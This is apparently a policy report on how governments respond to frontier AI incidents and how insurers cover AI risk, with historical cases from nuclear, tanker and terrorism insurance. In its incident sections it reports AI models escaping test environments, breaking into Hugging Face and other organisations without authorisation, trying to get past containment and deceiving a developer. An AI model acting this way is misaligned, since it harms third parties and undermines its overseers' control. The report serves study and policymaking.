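In California, Cal OES must review each developer's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives the office no power to halt a model. The office has some relevant expertise. Its reporting portal appears on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the center coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. At least one contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also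 now works at Cal OES. It is unclear how many of the office's staff could investigate a frontier model.

New York put its new AI office inside a financial regulator with almost a decade of experience in cybersecurity rules. Large developers will fund the office, so its budget need not depend on taxpayers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, lets the office consider requiring further information after an incident. The office could use this power to ask for logs or a repair plan, but it could not order a developer to switch off a model because of an incident.

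The Illinois General Assembly gave its officials no power to halt a model either. Large developers must cover the emergency agency's costs, but they do not have to publish how they respond to incidents until January 2028. Throughout 2027, Illinois officials could therefore receive an incident report without having seen the developer's response plan, unless the company has published one to comply with another state's law.

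An attorney general can investigate and sue, which helps establish who was at fault but is a slow way to contain harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion and later subpoenaed OpenAI about that and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued the company in November, four months after the intrusion.

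European authorities have stronger powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under Article 73, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include having the product withdrawn. But withdrawing a product from the market may do little about an unreleased model, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

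California may get comparable powers if legislators authorize the shutdown orders that Newsom's advisers proposed. A developer could ask a court to suspend such an order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance, UA.News reports.

The states also give different reasons for reporting. California's legislature found that reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond", according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature adopted much of the same passage but kept only "monitor". New York's wording more accurately describes what either state can do at present.

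### From detection to repair

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why a report to a government often comes too late to help with the first steps of a response. A reporting deadline starts only after somebody notices the incident, and here the victim noticed first. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, credits Hugging Face with detecting and containing the agent. OpenAI later found that its own models were responsible and announced this on 21 July, eight days after the last recorded action. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

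The next step is to contain the harm. The victim of an attack by an AI agent can disconnect servers, cancel stolen passwords and block the attacker's accounts, as in an ordinary cyberattack, but these steps protect only that victim. The agent can move on to someone else, and OpenAI's models had already reached accounts on several other services. Only the developer could stop the models themselves. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies that other people run.

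Speed makes containment harder. At a steady pace, 17,600 actions over five days would be about 10,500 every 72 hours, so a developer could meet the New York deadline after its model had taken more than 10,000 further actions. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that firewalls and malware detection may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

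Responders also have to save the evidence. A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, suggests using the first six hours, before anyone settles on an explanation, to secure logs, record which version of the model was running and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. A model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day, and its developer may update it in the meantime, so investigators without the original version may never reproduce the failure.

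Saving evidence can conflict with fixing the problem. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A hospital with a faulty diagnostic system wants it corrected immediately. The provider can usually meet both needs by keeping an exact copy of the faulty version. None of the three states' reporting rules requires developers to keep such a copy or the logs.

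Finding the cause of an AI incident often takes more than finding a bug. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped partly through an ordinary software flaw, which engineers can fix, but engineers also had to ask why the models kept going once they were outside. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to calling them "rogue", since OpenAI had given them a task and the means to pursue it. If she is right, better test environments and clearer limits might prevent a repeat. But if the models tend to break into other people's systems whenever that helps with a task, the same problem could occur when ordinary customers use them. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI, which gave them little time to distinguish between these explanations.

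Responders must warn others who may be at risk. Many products share a model, so a fault in it may affect companies that have never dealt directly with its developer. OpenAI says it notified the organisations its models had affected. Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

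Publicly warning about a flaw is riskier when no repair is ready, because the warning could teach attackers how to exploit it. The maker of ordinary software can usually publish a patch along with the warning. If someone finds a sentence that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the developer may have no single line of code to correct. The developer can add a filter, remove some of the model's tools, return to an older version or retrain the model. But a filter may miss a reworded attack, and retraining may take weeks and change how the model behaves in every product built on it.

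The last step is to restore service. After the Replit agent deleted a live database, the company needed its data back. If a developer shuts down a model, its customers need a substitute. A clinic that uses the model to sort urgent calls may have to bring in extra staff at once. An official considering a shutdown must therefore weigh the harm from the model against the harm from its absence, which is easier if important customers have already tested a fallback.

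### The responders that exist

Company engineers have the best chance of stopping an incident because they can inspect the model and its logs and shut the model down, but they may also want to protect their employer from embarrassment.

Public computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) have decades of experience with hacked networks. Carnegie Mellon University's team was founded in 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet, and the university added a team for AI security incidents in 2023. Such teams can coordinate victims and spread warnings, both of which were useful in the Hugging Face case, but they can't repair a closed model without its developer.

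Emergency agencies know even less about models, but they can deal with the consequences of an incident. If an AI agent shut down a water utility, an emergency agency could deliver water and help hospitals long before anyone understood the agent's behaviour. That makes Cal OES a reasonable place to send a report about danger to life, but less obviously the right place to work out why a model deceived its developer.

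Some governments are adding AI specialists. In August 2026 Governor Newsom ordered an AI cyber defence programme within California's cybersecurity centre and an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to promote AI incident response and called for a national centre where companies and officials could share information about AI threats.

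Other public capacity is shrinking. California Governor Gavin Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), says the Trump administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut about $707 million, or 30%, from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Newsom is a political opponent of President Trump, and Congress need not adopt the cut. But a centre that had monitored threats for thousands of state and local governments at no charge lost its federal funding in late 2025, and the free service has already ended. California now pays for its own public bodies to join the centre, but small towns in other states may have to pay for their own membership.

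### How quickly the work can pile up

Reports can multiply within weeks. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches caused by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least an eightfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, although companies reported stolen data rather than faulty models.

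A frontier AI office would receive far fewer reports under the present definitions. If a broader definition brought in 300 a year and each took an analyst two days to check, three analysts could roughly keep up, provided the reports arrived evenly. If half arrived in one month, the office would need 15 analysts that month. It could not hire 12 more specialists that quickly, so it would have to borrow them or decide which reports to read first.

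Software emergencies can leave even less time. In October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which runs much of the web, after word had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. They could do this because they controlled the sites and could act before anyone had attacked them. A business that depends on another company's AI model can stop using it, but it can't protect anyone from copies of the model running elsewhere.

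OpenAI's autumn pause shows how fast a developer can act when it chooses to. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If OpenAI discovered the problem on the day it stopped, the pause ended four days before a California report would have been due. OpenAI acted without an official order, which is reassuring about its decision in September, but voluntary pauses don't protect the public from a developer that decides to carry on.

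### Practising before an emergency

Exercises can show whether a response plan works, though public ones have so far concentrated on communication. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which they talked through their response to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise that September. The following January, it published a playbook that explains what information companies should voluntarily share and what the agency will do with it.

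A tabletop exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to call the developer, but not whether the developer's shutdown mechanism works. OpenAI now tests its own controls separately. Its strongest models continually try to get past its containment, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and persuade a manager to act.

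Somani and colleagues recommend that developers run regular training exercises, and they warn that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A state could test both points cheaply by sending a simulated report to its own office on a Friday evening. It could measure how long the office took to reach an engineer at the developer and how long the engineer took to stop a test model, and check whether the logs were complete. If nobody answered until Monday, the 24-hour rule would have failed for a reason unrelated to AI expertise.

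### Whether to collect reports first

Some supporters of reporting laws want incidents reported even though they accept that governments cannot yet respond well. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

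Aviation gives this view some support. NASA can't ground an aircraft, but since 1976 it has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, looked for patterns in them and warned the industry. Governments could look for patterns in AI incident reports to decide whom to hire. If 25 of 40 reports required someone to reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs, a state would know that it needed people who could do that more than it needed biologists.

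But NASA's system works alongside a regulator that can ground aircraft, and it provides lessons from near misses as well as crashes. The state AI laws mostly require reports only after a disaster. Disasters should be rare, so the laws may produce very little evidence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A response team could learn a great deal from those cases, but developers may not have had to report most of them.

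Secrecy also limits what people can learn from incident reports. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will share information with legislators and the governor, but companies' trade secrets may be removed (CalMatters, 2025). Some secrecy is sensible, since a report may describe an attack that still works. But if only officials see the details, a hospital that uses the same model may repeat the mistake, and insurers can't use the cases to estimate losses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the reports' consequences are also unclear.

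Reports are worth collecting before a full response service exists, if they include near misses and somebody studies them, but collecting them is a poor reason to postpone emergency powers. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that states should build the capacity to track threats from AI and carry out countermeasures. A basic version of this capacity would need far fewer people than an audit profession. Each frontier developer could give the state a contact who answers at any hour and prove once a year that it can shut down its models. The state could keep a few specialists on call who already know those models.

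From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will be the first test of how much California's reports reveal. The summary could include how long each incident went unnoticed, who stopped it and what help was missing. If it contains no incidents after a year like 2026, legislators will know that they need to change the definition of an incident before they can learn anything about the response.

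## How much AI risk insurers will cover

A law that relies on insurers to pay for AI accidents works only if they are willing to sell enough cover.

Most of the AI losses that insurers would pay for today fall under policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. For example, a general liability policy may cover a customer's injury whether an employee or a chatbot gave the dangerous advice. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers mostly haven't charged for this risk, and many now want the option to exclude it.

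### What insurers are removing

Many US insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. CG 40 47 is the broadest and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work. A business with CG 40 48 in its policy could still be covered if its chatbot's advice injured a customer, but not if the chatbot defamed a competitor.

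Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI by any person or entity, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Suppose a shop's delivery contractor plans its routes with AI and one of its vans hits a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's lawyer mentions the route planner, the shop's insurer could refuse to pay, even if the planner had nothing to do with the crash. But a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text is arguably ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous terms in the customer's favour, so the insurer might still have to pay.

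More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

The 80% figure counts requests rather than policies, and an insurer with permission may never use it. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, for instance, said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's advice to policyholders, explains that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover.

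The exclusions could still spread. Verisk is considering new exclusions for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think the warnings about silent cover are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies.

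### What a company can buy

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. Munich Re, which has done so since 2018, agrees on a level of accuracy with the customer and pays if the model falls below it. Armilla covers errors such as hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers failures by AI agents, including data leaks. Testudo covers lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI, and Coalition pays for help in responding to deepfakes.

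Some AI insurance excludes the businesses that may need it most. CSIS reports that AXA XL's generative AI cover is only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so it does not help a business that uses ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a model much more easily when its customer controls it.

The limits are low compared with the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

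| Cover | Highest reported limit | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | $25 million | 2.5% |
| AIUC | $50 million | 5% |
| Munich Re | $50 million | 5% |
| OpenAI's own cover for emerging AI risks | $300 million | 30% |

Large companies often combine policies from several insurers, and 20 policies of $50 million would add up to $1 billion. But several of the specialist insurers depend on backers in the same Lloyd's of London market, so their limits may not all be available to one customer. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, said in the Hindustan Times article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

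A rich developer could pay for a $1 billion accident itself. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. But a developer's customers might recover little of a large loss from it, because developers' contracts usually limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $60,000 a year and faces a $5 million injury claim could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The clinic's own insurer would have to cover the other $4.94 million, unless the policy excludes AI.

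Cover may grow quickly from this low base. Trout and colleagues think large businesses could buy billions of dollars of affirmative cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. According to CSIS's summary of their argument, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyberattacks.

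### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of this market, describing it as it stood in May 2026. It lists 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products offer affirmative AI cover, six are older types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product from public documents, using AI models to help find and check sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious answer if doubt remained.

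They found no public position for 969 combinations, or 68%. Of the other 461, they classified 243 as affirmative cover, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. They then sorted the threats into four groups:

- **Affirmatively insured.** Several products name these threats, which include hallucinations, copyright infringement and a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.
- **Silent.** Payment depends on how a court reads an older policy. One example is an attack that runs up a company's AI bill.
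- **Actively excluded.** Some insurers refuse to cover these threats, although others may accept them. Berkley's exclusion for directors' and professional liability alone covers 39 of the 55.
- **Outside ordinary private insurance.** Leung and colleagues place three threats here. One is an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out, which makes it easy to trick into leaking the data. The owner should remove one of these abilities before looking for insurance. Another is a company that knowingly exaggerates what its AI can do, since insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception. The last is dependence on a few shared models, the only one of the three that they regard as a new problem for insurers.

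These results describe what insurers advertise, not what they would pay. The coders marked hallucinations as covered if a product page mentioned them, without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper limit.

The choice of products also affects the totals. More than half of the 26 products were AI policies, so, unsurprisingly, slightly more than half of the visible positions were affirmative. A small specialist's policy counts as much as an ISO form that any US insurer can adopt. The study is therefore more useful for learning which threats insurers treat differently than for estimating how much of the economy has cover.

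Insurers may also prefer risks they can measure to those that happen most often. A companion study matched the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which caused none of those incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. But gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, so public records probably understate it.

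### One faulty model, a thousand claims

Insurers find it hard to raise coverage limits when many customers rely on the same AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer sells 1,000 policies and each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. The insurer should expect to pay $100 million in an average year whether or not the losses share a cause, but a bad year can cost far more if they do. This matters because insurers often decide how much money they need by estimating what they would pay in the worst year out of 200.

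| Cause of the losses | Average year | 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own mistakes | $100 million | About $190 million |
| Faults in three models, each used by a third of customers | $100 million | About $3.3 billion |
| A fault in one model that every customer uses | $100 million | $10 billion |

In the first row, the losses are independent. The insurer receives about ten claims a year, and the number exceeds 19 in fewer than one year in 200. In the last row, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and receives 1,000 claims at once in the remaining year.

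The insurer has to keep enough money to survive a bad year. If it collects $100 million in premiums to cover the average loss, it needs about $90 million more if losses are independent, or $9.9 billion more if they share one cause. If investors want a 10% yearly return on that extra money, each policy has to cost about $109,000 in the first case and $1.09 million in the second. Few customers would pay over $1 million a year for a policy that pays out $10 million once a century on average.

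A faulty AI model could affect customers on every continent within hours. Hurricanes also produce many claims at once, but insurers know which areas they threaten and can balance them with others. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such combined losses across many insurers' customers. Investors could in principle take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a defined disaster, but there is no agreed measure of model failure comparable to wind speed for storms.

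An insurer can protect itself by excluding faults in the underlying model. This puts it back in the situation described in the first row of the table, but its customers lose cover for the failures they are least able to prevent. The insurer could instead offer better terms to customers who can switch to a second model when the first fails. This helps only if the customer has tested the switch and the two models don't share the same fault.

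The policy also has to define what counts as a single event. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong tax advice to 400 people, who each lose $20,000, and the company must bear the first $50,000 of each event. The insurer pays $7.95 million if the losses count as one event, but nothing if they count as 400, because each loss is below $50,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that the contract specify what makes AI losses related, such as coming from the same faulty dataset.

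### Whether insurers make AI safer

Insurers can make customers safer if they can see what customers do. Suppose a safeguard costs $30,000 a year and reduces a company's expected claims from $100,000 to $40,000. An insurer that can check the safeguard can cut the premium by $60,000, so the company gains $30,000 by installing it. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge everyone the same price, and a company that already has the safeguard can save $30,000 by dropping it.

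In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026), who works for AIUC, argues that AI companies have too little reason to be careful because they are racing one another, their competitors benefit from any safety research they publish, and they could go bankrupt before paying for a catastrophe. Trout says an insurer that covers several AI companies would gain more from that research than any one company would, just as a fire insurer with customers all along a street gains when one house becomes harder to burn.

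Testing can partly make up for the lack of past claims. For example, testers can feed false data to one agent in a group and see whether the others spread it. Trout argues that insurers can price rare disasters on little data if they knowingly cover them, as nuclear insurers did in the 1970s. Even a crude premium based on a company's size or use of AI makes it more expensive to expand quickly.

Research that benefits every insurer is harder to fund, because an insurer that paid for it would also be helping its competitors. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to support a joint research body, as car insurers do for crash tests. It could study "circuit breakers" that slow down large numbers of AI agents when they start to behave strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

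Sceptics point to the record of cyber insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff, as CSIS summarises their research, found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require basic protections such as a second login step. Both accounts can be true, but cyber insurers took a long time to adopt these practices.

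Insurers have little data on AI losses. Known losses range from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average would be almost meaningless. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. The most capable models can be the hardest to assess. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate models that developers release only to selected users.

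Many underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, may also lack the skill to judge AI risk. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups, so the gap is at most weak evidence that underwriters misjudge the risk.

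Low coverage limits weaken insurers' incentive to reduce harm from disasters, which is where lawmakers most want that incentive. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $10 billion. It therefore has little reason to spend extra on making a disaster less severe, though it still has good reason to prevent common accidents. As a result, insurers are more likely to improve a bank's AI customer-service agent than to stop a frontier developer from losing control of a model.

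Insurance can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Trout concedes that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might make directors more careful but staff more reluctant to put such problems in writing.

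### Standards written for underwriters

An audit helps an insurer only if the auditor checks things that affect losses. Trout and colleagues compare four documents that an underwriter might use. The table shows how each deals with hallucinations.

| Standard | What it asks for | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General checks that a system works; no mention of hallucinations | Every few years |
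| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Recommended safeguards, none of them compulsory | Every few years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | A general check on outputs | Unknown |
| AIUC-1, from AIUC | Specific safeguards and a passing score in outside tests | Every quarter |

AIUC-1 comes closest to what an underwriter needs, because test scores predict claims better than a company's written policies. But three of the paper's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, which owns the standard and requires customers to meet it before buying its insurance. AIUC loses money if it certifies unsafe agents, but it also can't sell insurance to companies it doesn't certify.

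AIUC-1 is designed for companies that build or use AI agents and has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. The Illinois audit covers those developers, but a developer could pass it without showing how often its model fails or how much each failure costs, which an underwriter would want to know. If legislators want audits to help insurers, they could require auditors to report test results and past incidents in a standard format.

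### Compulsory insurance

CSIS reports that AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that for nuclear power. Trout would first encourage AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If that failed, the government could require cover for catastrophes and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company.

Lawmakers have taken up compulsory insurance for some kinds of AI. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability law left out this requirement, and the Commission withdrew the proposal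 in 2025. It is unclear whether any jurisdiction has proposed or enacted such a requirement for developers of general-purpose models.

The required amount would be hard to set. Developers could probably buy $50 million of cover today, but that would pay for only a twentieth of a $1 billion catastrophe. If six developers each needed $1 billion, insurers would have to commit $6 billion. The highest publicly reported limit for this risk is OpenAI's, at $300 million. Trout and colleagues believe that private insurers could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Insurers may therefore have enough money for this mandate but be unwilling to risk it on AI.

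Large developers could get around a shortage of cover by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored this. A captive sets money aside for victims, but it gives nobody outside the parent company a financial reason to inspect the parent's safety. If the law accepted captives, large developers could comply without any new scrutiny. If it didn't, they would have to compete with smaller developers for the little cover on sale.

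A mutual would be more independent, since no single developer would control it. But it would have very few members to share a loss. If six developers each contributed $500 million, the mutual would have $3 billion, and one $10 billion accident would cost more than three times that. Its inspectors would also need to examine every member's models and know about their safety problems, so each developer would have to trust an insurer partly owned by its competitors.

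## What happened when other laws required scarce insurance

When a law requires insurance that nobody sells, companies must either break the law or stop work. US lawmakers faced this problem with nuclear reactors, oil tankers and underground fuel tanks, and a similar one after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In all four cases, companies got cover only after the government changed the terms or new suppliers appeared. Some of those changes gave companies less reason to prevent accidents.

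### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Insurers were reluctant to sell it because a single accident could cost more than they could pay, they had too little evidence to predict losses, and they could collect premiums on only a few reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, lists these obstacles in its 2021 report to Congress.

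In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large nuclear reactors to carry as much private insurance as they could get, then $60 million. The government promised to pay up to another $500 million, and the Act capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Insurers formed pools so that each company would bear only a small part of a loss. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, now writes all US nuclear liability policies.

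In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise to cover nuclear accident costs with payments from reactor owners. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors must share the excess. By November 1982 there were enough reactors to make the government's promise unnecessary for nearly all accidents at large plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists the current amounts.

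| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The insurers' pool | $500 million |
| Shared industry layer | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay | Not fixed |

Reactor owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

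The system's largest claims so far came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

No US accident has yet needed the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $42 billion or more.

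Nearly all the growth in cover came from the industry's shared layer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that the insurers' own limit, adjusted for inflation, has barely risen since 1957, even though the business has been profitable. Insurers did become good at judging the risk. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, but later accident data supported the insurers' estimate.

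### Oil tankers

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Shipowners had to prove they could pay for a spill up to a limit, which for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size). The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker had to prove it could pay $120 million. Ships without a Coast Guard certificate could not use US ports.

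Most owners already had spill insurance from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. But the Act let victims sue the guarantor of an owner's liability directly, and it left the guarantor few of an insurer's usual defences. The clubs refused to sign the guarantees because they feared having to pay claims their policies would not cover.

The Coast Guard kept the requirement but gave tanker owners until the end of 1994 to meet it. It also accepted substitutes for an insurance policy, such as a surety bond (a financial firm's promise to pay) or proof that the owner had enough assets of its own. New companies, including Shoreline Mutual in Bermuda, began to sell the guarantees, and tankers kept arriving. The clubs, which had objected to the legal form of the guarantee but had been willing to cover the risk all along, went on insuring the spills.

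Congress provided the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to cover damage above the shipowner's limit. The fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. An oil company pays the same tax whether its ships are safe or dangerous, so Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The 1990 Act included some strict regulation, notably a requirement that tankers have double hulls, which Congress phased in over 25 years.

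### Underground fuel tanks

In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring most petrol stations to show that they could pay $1 million for a leak. Many stations had old steel tanks that might already be leaking, and insurers did not want to cover pollution that had started before they sold the policy.

The EPA set earlier deadlines for companies with more tanks. Those with at least 1,000 had to comply by January 1989, while those with 12 or fewer originally had until October 1990. Many small owners still could not find affordable insurance, so the agency extended their deadline to the end of 1993. Most states set up funds to pay for leaks, typically using fees on fuel or tanks, and the EPA accepted these funds in place of insurance.

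The state funds made compliance much easier, but many charged owners of old and new tanks the same. Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, and owners had to buy private insurance, which was priced higher for riskier tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the switch from a state fund to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. This is unusually direct evidence that cheap public cover can cause accidents, although it concerns a simple technology whose condition an insurer can check.

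### Terrorism after 2001

Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, according to Trout. In this case, the requirement to insure came mainly from lenders. Many building loans required full insurance, so major construction projects stopped when terrorism cover disappeared.

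The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism cover to business customers and committed the government to paying most of the losses from a very large attack. Insurers returned to the market. The programme was supposed to last three years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay.

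Britain had faced the same shortage after Irish Republican Army bombs damaged London's financial district in 1992 and 1993. The government helped insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual that shares terrorism losses among them and that the state backs. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from terrorist cyberattacks, which shows that an existing backstop can be adapted to a digital risk. CSIS makes the same point about the American programme.

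### What each solution costs

| Solution | Where lawmakers or insurers used it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of insurers | Nuclear power | Customers have only one seller |
| Cap on liability | Nuclear power, tankers | Victims or taxpayers bear losses above the cap |
| Bond or the company's own assets | Tankers, fuel tanks | A company that insures itself has no insurer checking its safety |
| Later deadlines for small companies | Fuel tanks | Victims of small companies may go unpaid for longer |
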